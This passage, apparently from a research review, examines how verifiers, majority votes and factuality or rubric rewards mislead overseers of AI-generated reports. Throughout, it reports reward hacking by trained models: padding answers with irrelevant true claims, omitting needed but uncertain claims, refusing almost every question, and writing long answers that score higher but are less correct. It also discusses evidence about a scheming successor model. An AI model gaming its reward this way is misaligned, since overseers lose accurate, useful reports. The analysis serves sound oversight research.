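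Overseers can also rank generators wrongly if they estimate t and f on one generator's output and reuse them for another's. Suppose 80% of a plain writer's claims are true and 70% of a smooth writer's are. The verifier accepts 90% of true claims from both, but it accepts 30% of the plain writer's false claims and 60% of the smooth writer's. The measured precision is then 78% for the plain writer and 81% for the smooth one. Correcting both with the plain writer's error rates gives 80% for the plain writer and 85% for the smooth one, which widens the smooth writer's mistaken lead. Correcting each with its own rates recovers the true values of 80% and 70%.

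Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, one AI judge's t and f differed by 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and by 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. When the judge's error rates on one model's answers were reused for the other's, the comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

VeriScore's errors are mostly false rejections. Two researchers from the study by Amatya and colleagues checked 300 claims against the evidence without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in Llama-3.1-8B's biographies. If the same error rates applied there, about 57% of those claims would have support. This is a rough estimate, because the checked sample deliberately included similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

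The choice of evidence can matter even more. Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered measured precision from 35% to 14%. Correcting for the verifier's mistakes in reading evidence would not fix this, because many true claims are not in the subject's Wikipedia article.

### When a majority accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion

Overseers often ask several verifiers about each claim and keep the majority verdict. Even if every verifier reasons consistently, the majority's verdicts can contradict each other. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court case heard by three judges. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

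| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem called the discursive dilemma. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on liability directly.

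Majority votes on the conditions can even conflict with a unanimous view of the conclusion. In another of their examples, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. All three think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition wins by two votes to one, yet all three oppose the plan.

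List and Pettit prove that other voting rules have this problem too. No procedure can guarantee consistent results for every set of consistent judges if it gives the judges equal influence and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. To stay consistent, the court must sometimes overrule the majority on a premise or the conclusion.

When a panel checks claims by majority vote, it is voting on the premises of a recommendation. Suppose most verifiers accept "The pipes will not last ten years" and most accept "No cheaper repair would work." The official may conclude that the panel supports replacing the pipes, even if only one verifier in three accepts both claims. Asking the panel to vote on the recommendation too would expose the conflict, but the official would still have to decide which vote to follow.

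### Evidence with a shared flaw

A single consistent judge can also combine accurate verdicts badly by treating them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from automated safety research. An AI model writes ten papers on whether its successor is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Each paper provides some evidence against scheming, and together they seem to make it very unlikely. But if all ten papers assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory could be wrong, scheming is much more likely than it seems.

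Suppose each of ten papers reports a test that a model without a hidden goal always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Now suppose all the tests depend on one theory that has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. If it is right, a scheming model passes each test 37.5% of the time. Its overall chance of passing any one test is still 50%, but its chance of passing all ten is now about 20%.

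Someone who started with a 50% probability of scheming would now lower it to 0.1% if they assumed the tests were independent, but only to 17% if they allowed for the shared theory. A hundred more tests of the same kind would barely lower the 17% figure. When fifty claims relied on one survey, however, the connection made them more likely to all be true. Shared errors therefore make agreement between a report's parts weaker evidence, but they don't always make the report less likely to be correct.

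Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same method. Bowkis and colleagues warn that others are hidden, because the AIs doing the research may share weights and training data, and human reviewers may share biases. A group of papers can also be dependent even when no two of them are, so comparing papers in pairs may miss the dependence.

For a panel of judges, a standard formula estimates how much shared errors reduce the value of their votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

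n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine AI judges was 0.39, which made them worth 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

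*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, whose votes were worth 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families or prompts didn't remove the shared errors. The paper also shows how these errors can affect a comparison of two sets of answers. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted every vote as independent found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair only once.

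An official who knows that thirty claims rest on one survey can assess the survey once instead of counting thirty confirmations. For larger bodies of evidence, Bowkis and colleagues suggest a safety engineering method for mapping which conclusions depend on which assumptions. But they argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't deal adequately with correlated uncertainty when they recombine the parts of a judgment. Relying on a few key papers would make the connections easier to trace, but if an AI model selects the papers, the overseer has to trust its selection. Similarly, a generator that picks five claims for the official to check may pick five that are unrelated to relining.

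## What do models learn when they are rewarded for supported claims?

When the reward counts supported claims, a little algebra shows which changes to a report training will favor.

### When adding a claim pays

One reward for factual writing is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. The 1 avoids a division by zero when an answer makes no claims. Suppose the generator could add one more claim, which the verifier would accept with probability q. The average reward would then be (S + q)/(T + 2), so the addition pays when

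(S + q)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1)

Multiplying out and canceling leaves

q > S/(T + 1)

The right-hand side is the current reward. A new claim therefore pays exactly when its chance of acceptance exceeds the report's current score.

A pipe report with 8 supported claims out of 10 earns a reward of 8/11, or 0.73. If the generator adds ten true statements about the town, such as its population and the year the town hall opened, the reward rises to 18/21, or 0.86, even though the advice is no better.

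This padding also reduces the incentive to include uncertain claims. Suppose an estimate of the relining cost has an 80% chance of being accepted. Adding it to the unpadded report would raise the average reward from 0.727 to 0.733, but adding it to the padded report would lower the average from 0.857 to 0.855.

By the same rule, dropping a claim raises the report's expected score when the claim's chance of acceptance is below the score the report would have without it. The formula doesn't account for how much the council needs the claim. The generator can therefore expect a higher score if it leaves out the forecast that bursts could double, which the town's records don't support.

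The 1 in S/(1 + T) also shifts the incentive from short answers, which plain precision favors, to long, safe ones. The formula gives a single true sentence 0.50 and a list of 50 true sentences 0.98, whereas plain precision gives both 1.00. Amatya and colleagues point out that the formula equals precision multiplied by T/(1 + T), so at equal precision the answer with more claims scores higher.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward closer to plain precision. Its factual part was the average estimated truthfulness of an answer's claims, so making more claims earned no extra credit. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, training raised Qwen2.5-14B's precision from 0.44 to 0.72 but lowered its recall from 0.66 to 0.37. On another set, LongFact, recall barely changed, but the trained model's answers won only 36.8%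 of comparisons with the original model's.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to prevent both short answers and padded ones. They note that a model can state one correct fact much more easily than fifty, so rewarding precision alone encourages it to say little. Adding a reward for detail encourages it to include irrelevant facts. In one early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

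Their reward has a term for each goal:

S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μR

The first term rewards precision. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims, with each further claim adding less than the one before. The third is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. In it, R is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

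The detail term makes riskier claims worthwhile. With λ = 0.1, a new claim in the report with 8 supported claims out of 10 is worth adding if it has a 65% chance of acceptance, instead of 73%. But the detail term also rewards padding. The relevance term can't always offset this, because with μ = 0.1 a report loses at most 0.1 when the judge rates it poorly, and the ten facts about the town earned 0.13 from the precision term alone.

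Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
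| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result comes from a model rewarded only for precision and relevance. Training raised its precision by 23.1 points and its number of supported claims by 23%, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers.

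The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers examined that version's answers and found that general, correct statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both precision and detail. An official who looked only at those two measures would choose this version. Rewarding precision alone also increased the number of supported claims, which fits the way S/(1 + T) favors longer answers.

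Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. However, this term is a pairwise comparison of whole answers, so it brings back the kind of judgment that claim checking was supposed to replace, along with the judge's biases, if any. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also did not have people check the results, and they used VeriScore as both the reward and the final measure, although they ran it with a different model for each.

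### A reproduction with much less training

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with five published methods for improving factuality, including this one, which they call FactGRPO. They tested every version on biographies, other fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions. None of the methods substantially improved on the original model in any of the four tests.

Two gains on biographies were statistically significant, but neither was much of an improvement. After a filter removed irrelevant claims, the FAITH method had higher precision, but it achieved this by cutting the average biography from 274 words to three. FactGRPO improved F1@K by 0.017 after the same filtering. That gain stopped being significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

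The researchers also saw the padding that the algebra predicts. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. The model had been trained without the relevance term, but when the researchers restored it in a second run, biographies with more irrelevant claims still tended to earn higher rewards.

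Irrelevant but supported claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. That was the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers (the highest was 46%), so it doesn't show that the reward caused the padding.

Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the models that gave long answers by 4 to 15 points. On biographies, FactGRPO lost 4 points and the untrained model lost 7. On the other instructions, FactGRPO lost 15 and the untrained model lost 13. All these losses are probably overestimates. The two researchers who checked VeriScore's verdicts also checked the filter's, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its removals.

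The reproduction is also a weak test of what full training would do. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They ran most methods only once on the shared model. In the first FactGRPO run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so that run can't show much about what the reward teaches. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points in that run, compared with 21 in the original study.

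Amatya and colleagues got a more favorable result when they tested the model released by the developers of FactAlign, another of the five methods. On 190 prompts, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it was trained from. When they retrained FactAlign themselves, using a smaller model and without some of the original data, the score got worse. The details of training may therefore matter as much as the reward.

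In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also tried a reward with terms for precision, detail and relevance, as a baseline for their own method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised recall from 67.7% to 80.6%, but precision stayed at about 63%, so the model made more supported claims without becoming more reliable. This is a second case in which the large published gain in precision did not appear, though researchers may put less effort into tuning a baseline than into tuning their own method.

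### Changing which claims count

An overseer can also remove worthless claims before calculating the score. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes claims that are obvious or repeated. Its program starts with statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "This person exists" or "This person breathes." It gives a claim more weight the harder the claim is to guess from those statements. It then picks the set of claims that has the greatest total weight without any claim implying another, and sends only those claims to the verifier.

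To test it, they trained Mistral-7B to write deliberately uninformative biographies and, in another version, repetitive ones:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

The worthless biographies scored far above the ordinary ones without Core. Adding Core moved the worthless biographies below the ordinary ones, whose scores fell by only a few points.

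Jiang and colleagues tested Core as a measure, not as a training reward, so no generator had learned to exploit it. Core would remove "Mill Street has water pipes" because any claim about those pipes implies it. The year the town hall opened is neither obvious nor repeated, so Core would probably keep that claim unless the overseer also used the optional relevance check.

Li and colleagues instead added credit for covering particular facts. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the original model, extracted the claims and kept those that Wikipedia supported. They then rewarded the model being trained for including these facts. Combined with the truthfulness reward, this credit restored recall on LongWiki to 0.68, although precision fell from 0.72 to 0.55. The model's win rate on LongFact rose from 36.8% to 94.6%, but its opponent was easy to beat because it was a base model that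 had only been shown some sample answers. The list of rewarded facts also contains only those that the original model already states, so it could easily leave out relining.

### One reward for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scores the whole answer instead of counting claims. A verifier compares the answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

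If an answer passes only when every claim in it passes, padding it with true but irrelevant statements doesn't increase the reward. However, the generator has a stronger incentive to leave things out. If an answer has a 70% chance of passing and the generator adds a claim that independently has a 90% chance of passing, the answer's chance falls to 63%. No added claim can raise that chance, and an answer that makes no claims always passes.

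Only the KL penalty, a separate term in the training objective, discourages empty answers. It lowers the objective as the model's behavior moves away from the original model's. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

Training with the single reward and a suitable penalty cut Qwen3-8B's claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong. In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the single reward and to 40.6% with a VeriScore reward. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers for general quality, the model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the single reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore.

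The verifier in this method checks only for contradictions. The forecast about bursts would pass because nothing in the town's records contradicts it, but a claim about an invented inspection that no document mentions would also pass.

Luo and colleagues could not repeat the improvement. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the same kind of reward, its precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas the original study reported that false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The two studies used different models to check the claims, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

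### Paying for "I don't know"

Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward gives "I don't know" the full score of 1 because it contains no errors. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined 55% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it mostly declined when it would have been wrong.

Other schemes give a smaller reward for declining to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for a refusal. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p, so answering has the higher expected reward when p is greater than r. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. The expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 only if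 p is above two-thirds.

Few models are right that often on hard questions. In four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing 97–100% of the time. In a fifth run, which combined preliminary training on examples with a lower learning rate, the model hardly ever refused.

KnowRL's released model shows how refusals can make a score misleading. Its accuracy on 500 hard questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this measure counts only the questions the model answered. Refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

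*To Answer or to Abstain* sets the refusal reward r separately for each question to prevent this. Before this training begins, developers estimate how often the model answers the question correctly, and r starts at one minus that rate. It starts at 0.2 for a question the model gets right 80% of the time and at 0.8 for one it gets right 20% of the time. A penalty that changes during training then lowers the reward.

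A model can also learn to avoid answering when the reward does not account for refusals. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training on legal questions with a reward based on surface features of the text. The share of responses that gave an answer in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole drop in accuracy. The paper proves that when such a reward has no penalty for abstaining, the best strategy is never to commit to an answer.

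Refusing to answer works poorly for a long report, because the generator may be able to give the correct number of bursts but not the cost of relining. In Luo and colleagues' tests on long answers, training Qwen3-8B to abstain when it was likely to be wrong lowered its average F1@K from 65.6% to 30.2%.

### Deciding claim by claim

Luo and colleagues' own method lets the model keep part of an answer. The model reasons through the question, labels each step as reliable or unreliable, and then writes an answer based on the reliable steps. To create training examples, the researchers scored the steps of existing reasoning with VeriScore and had GPT-5 remove or soften anything in each final answer that depended on an unreliable step. The model then learned to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answers.

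On Qwen3-8B, this training raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and average F1@K from 65.6% to 69.1%, but lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. A further stage of training, with a larger model as the teacher, raised recall to 76.8% and lowered precision by about one point. The final answers were 63% shorter than the original model's.

The paper justifies the labels with a simple rule. Suppose a true statement is worth u₁ and a false one costs u₂. Stating something that is true with probability p is worth u₁p − u₂(1 − p) on average, so it pays when

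p > u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

If a false statement does as much harm as a true one does good, the model should state any claim that is more likely true than false, whatever else the report contains. Under S/(1 + T), however, the required probability depends on how well the rest of the report scores, so padding the report can lead the model to leave out the estimate for relining.

Luo and colleagues use the same threshold for every step, but the rule also allows different values for different claims. If the council values a correct estimate for relining at 3 points and a wrong one at −2, the generator should include the estimate when it is at least 40% likely to be right. If the opening year of the town hall is worth nothing to the council, the generator should never include it. But an official who has never heard of relining would not assign a value to an estimate for it.

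## Do checklists written in advance give better incentives?

An engineer who knows about relining can help the official by writing a rubric for the pipe report before the generator drafts it. Unlike a claim check, a rubric can penalize an omission. Any report that never mentions relining fails the criterion "Compares replacing the pipes with relining them."

### How a rubric becomes a reward

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is a collection of such criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test based on Chinese clinical cases, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria apply to many.

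Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. Positive points go to content that an answer should include, and negative points to faults. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 answers with these criteria, of which 28,962 described content to include and 12,218 described content to avoid. A model judges each criterion separately, and the score is a weighted sum:

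score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer matches the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with enough faults can score below zero.

Suppose the engineer writes six criteria for the pipe report:

| Criterion | Points | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares replacement with relining | 8 | No | Yes |
| Estimates the total cost | 5 | Yes | Yes |
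| Gives last year's number of bursts | 4 | Yes | No |
| Describes the effect on traffic | 4 | Yes | No |
| Recommends consulting an engineer | 4 | Yes | No |
| States a wrong pressure limit | −5 | No | No |

Report A scores 17/25, or 0.68, and report B scores 13/25, or 0.52. Report A loses eight points for leaving out relining, but it still wins because it earns 12 points for easier items that B skips.

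### When the verifier is too generous

How well a rubric works also depends on the verifier that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using automatically generated rubrics. They compared rewards from two verifiers. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with them on 92% of both. The three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were not used in training.

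Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started to accept. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger judges rejected:

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the newly awarded credit was probably undeserved. The true share may be higher, because the count excluded any case where even one judge dissented. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

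Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these mistakes into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, it might accept a report that gives the cost of relining but not how long the coating lasts, when the criterion requires both. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied, such as a budget warning that the report never states. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different point, such as a paragraph on patching leaks when the criterion is about relining. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both.

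*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows that a verifier may give credit for a criterion even when the answer lacks the required content. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had accepted before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. In one case, a heart patient asked how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier gave it credit for asking.

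Training with the weak verifier still improved the answers for a while. On HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues used only for testing, the medical model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score ended at 31.6%.

An overseer without access to stronger judges needs another way to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the generator write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the generator learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In the weak runs, the difference stopped shrinking at around the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

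The same experiment suggests a good rubric can be used more simply, by showing it to the model that writes the answers. When the untrained model was given the medical rubric, its answers scored 0.75 with the stronger judges. Without the rubric, the model trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria but had to be given them. The official might therefore gain more by giving the engineer's list to the generator than by training on it, although the list would then be less useful as an independent test.

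### Higher scores and worse answers

A strong verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger judges to compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers got worse:

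| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings were not neutral, since they told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have penalized length less, but the drop in correctness is a loss however much weight an overseer gives to length.

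Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long. It is much easier for an engineer to list ten things a pipe report should mention than all the ways it could mislead the council. This evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't train on a more balanced rubric for comparison.

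The decline was smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This probably has more to do with the questions than with HealthBench's rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues note are better balanced. Those rubrics weren't part of the training, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them.

### What adding up points rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and attributes it to adding up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the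 particular person, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, so coverage alone would have made the training look like an improvement.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for this case. The first requires a referral with the right urgency, stated directly enough that the parent isn't distracted from seeking care. A longer answer doesn't help meet this criterion and can easily make it harder to meet. The second requires the answer either to ask for missing details or to explain what to do in each likely situation.

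The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test changed it by +0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation changed it by −0.9. Neither change was larger than the +1.1 from a paraphrase that kept the meaning, so the reward effectively did not penalize either edit. A generator could gain about six points by dropping the key advice and adding one medical term.

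The paper explains this by how hard each point is to earn. A reminder to drink water can be worth as much as the correct decision about emergency care, but it takes the generator far less skill. Under a weighted sum, points from the reminder can make up for points lost on the emergency care decision.

### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, divides each checklist into two to five groups. A report earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, and it meets a negative criterion by avoiding the fault described. Suppose the engineer puts the comparison with relining, the cost estimate and the correct pressure limit into one group worth 18 points, and the other three criteria into a group worth 12. Report A fails the first group and scores 12/30, or 0.40. Report B fails only the second and scores 18/30, or 0.60, so the report that includes the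 comparison with relining now scores higher.

ProRubric also has a model rewrite each group as a short description and add a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups. An answer gets no points from the group on emergencies if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

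The researchers compared this remedy with several other changes to the reward:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
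| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Cutting the answers' length by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the harm. Reweighting the criteria, including giving triple points to the most critical ones, didn't help. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The ProRubric model answered the parent in 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

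Even so, every model in the table that learned from the rubrics scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material still raises the score, and the model trained with it wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. In the edit test, deleting the key recommendation lowered the ProRubric score by only 2.2 points. This may be because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group and had no points there to lose.

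The measured size of the harm also depends on the judge. The scores above came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65). A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a fall in appropriateness of 8 points instead of 28. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also measured a large fall and ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek.

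Rubrics did much less damage when the researchers used them to choose training examples. They trained another model to imitate answers that had each scored the highest of six on a rubric. Its appropriateness reached 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six answers optimizes less strongly for a rubric's score than reinforcement learning does, though good examples could also explain the result. However, this model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

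*ClinConsensus* limits compensation differently, by giving no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 of 30 criteria. This excludes thin answers but doesn't make any particular criterion essential, so a pipe report could still pass without mentioning relining.

### Where the harm did not appear

The same study trained separate models for science, dialogue and creative or practical writing. To compare them with medicine, the researchers scored appropriateness on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out material that doesn't help. They also asked two judges to compare the untrained model with the one trained on added-up points, without a rubric. The last two columns leave out ties:

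| Domain | Change, points added up | Change, ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

Writing improved on every measure. The appropriateness score fell in dialogue, but both judges still preferred the trained model's answers. The two judges disagreed almost completely about science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek judged the extra content worth the length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not.

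Whether a longer answer is worse therefore depends partly on what the answer is for. A parent with a feverish baby needs one decision, while a researcher reviewing a field may want every known method. On a test of this kind of review, ProRubric scored slightly below plain addition.

The paper's edit test explains some of the pattern. In medicine, naming an item earned 32% as much reward as adding real substance, compared with 13% in dialogue and no detectable reward in writing or science. A science criterion might require deriving an energy threshold, which a generator can't do just by mentioning the term. But the test doesn't explain why writing improved so much, and the paper leaves that question open. The domains also differed in their rubrics, not only their tasks. Science had 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative points, while the other domains had 27 to 32, all positive.

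### Incomplete criteria or additive scoring?

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the engineer forgets to include relining in the rubric, a report that omits it won't be penalized, however the remaining criteria are combined. If the rubric includes relining but adds up points, the generator can omit it and make up the lost points on easier items.

Mahmoud and colleagues blame incomplete criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames addition, but an additional experiment in the second paper supports both. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness in medicine then changed as follows:

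| | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Points added up | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The new criterion helped under both scoring rules, and ProRubric helped with or without the new criterion. Using both recovered about 60% of the loss, so each explanation seems to account for part of it.

The table doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a more complete checklist from the effect of how scores are combined. The added criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' test criteria, which makes completeness look more effective than it might be in practice. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements that the original rubric lacked, so its row doesn't test grouping alone. Giving the whole checklist one overall score has a similar problem, because the judge may consider unlisted qualities. The best evidence against adding up the criteria's scores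 is the run that grouped the original wording, which gained 8.9 points with no new requirements. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) also reports less reward hacking after changing how a reward combines a rubric's dimensions.

A better test would have physicians fill the gaps in the training rubrics without seeing the test criteria. Researchers could then train the same generator on the original rubrics and on the completed ones, using each set in two runs, one that adds up points and one that groups the unchanged criteria. Other physicians would compare the answers without a rubric. If the completed rubrics prevented the harm even when points were added up, missing criteria would be the main cause. If answers still got worse under addition but not under grouping, addition would be the main cause. The runs would need a strong verifier, because giving answers credit they didn't deserve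 could cause the same decline.

### Repairing the rubric before or during training

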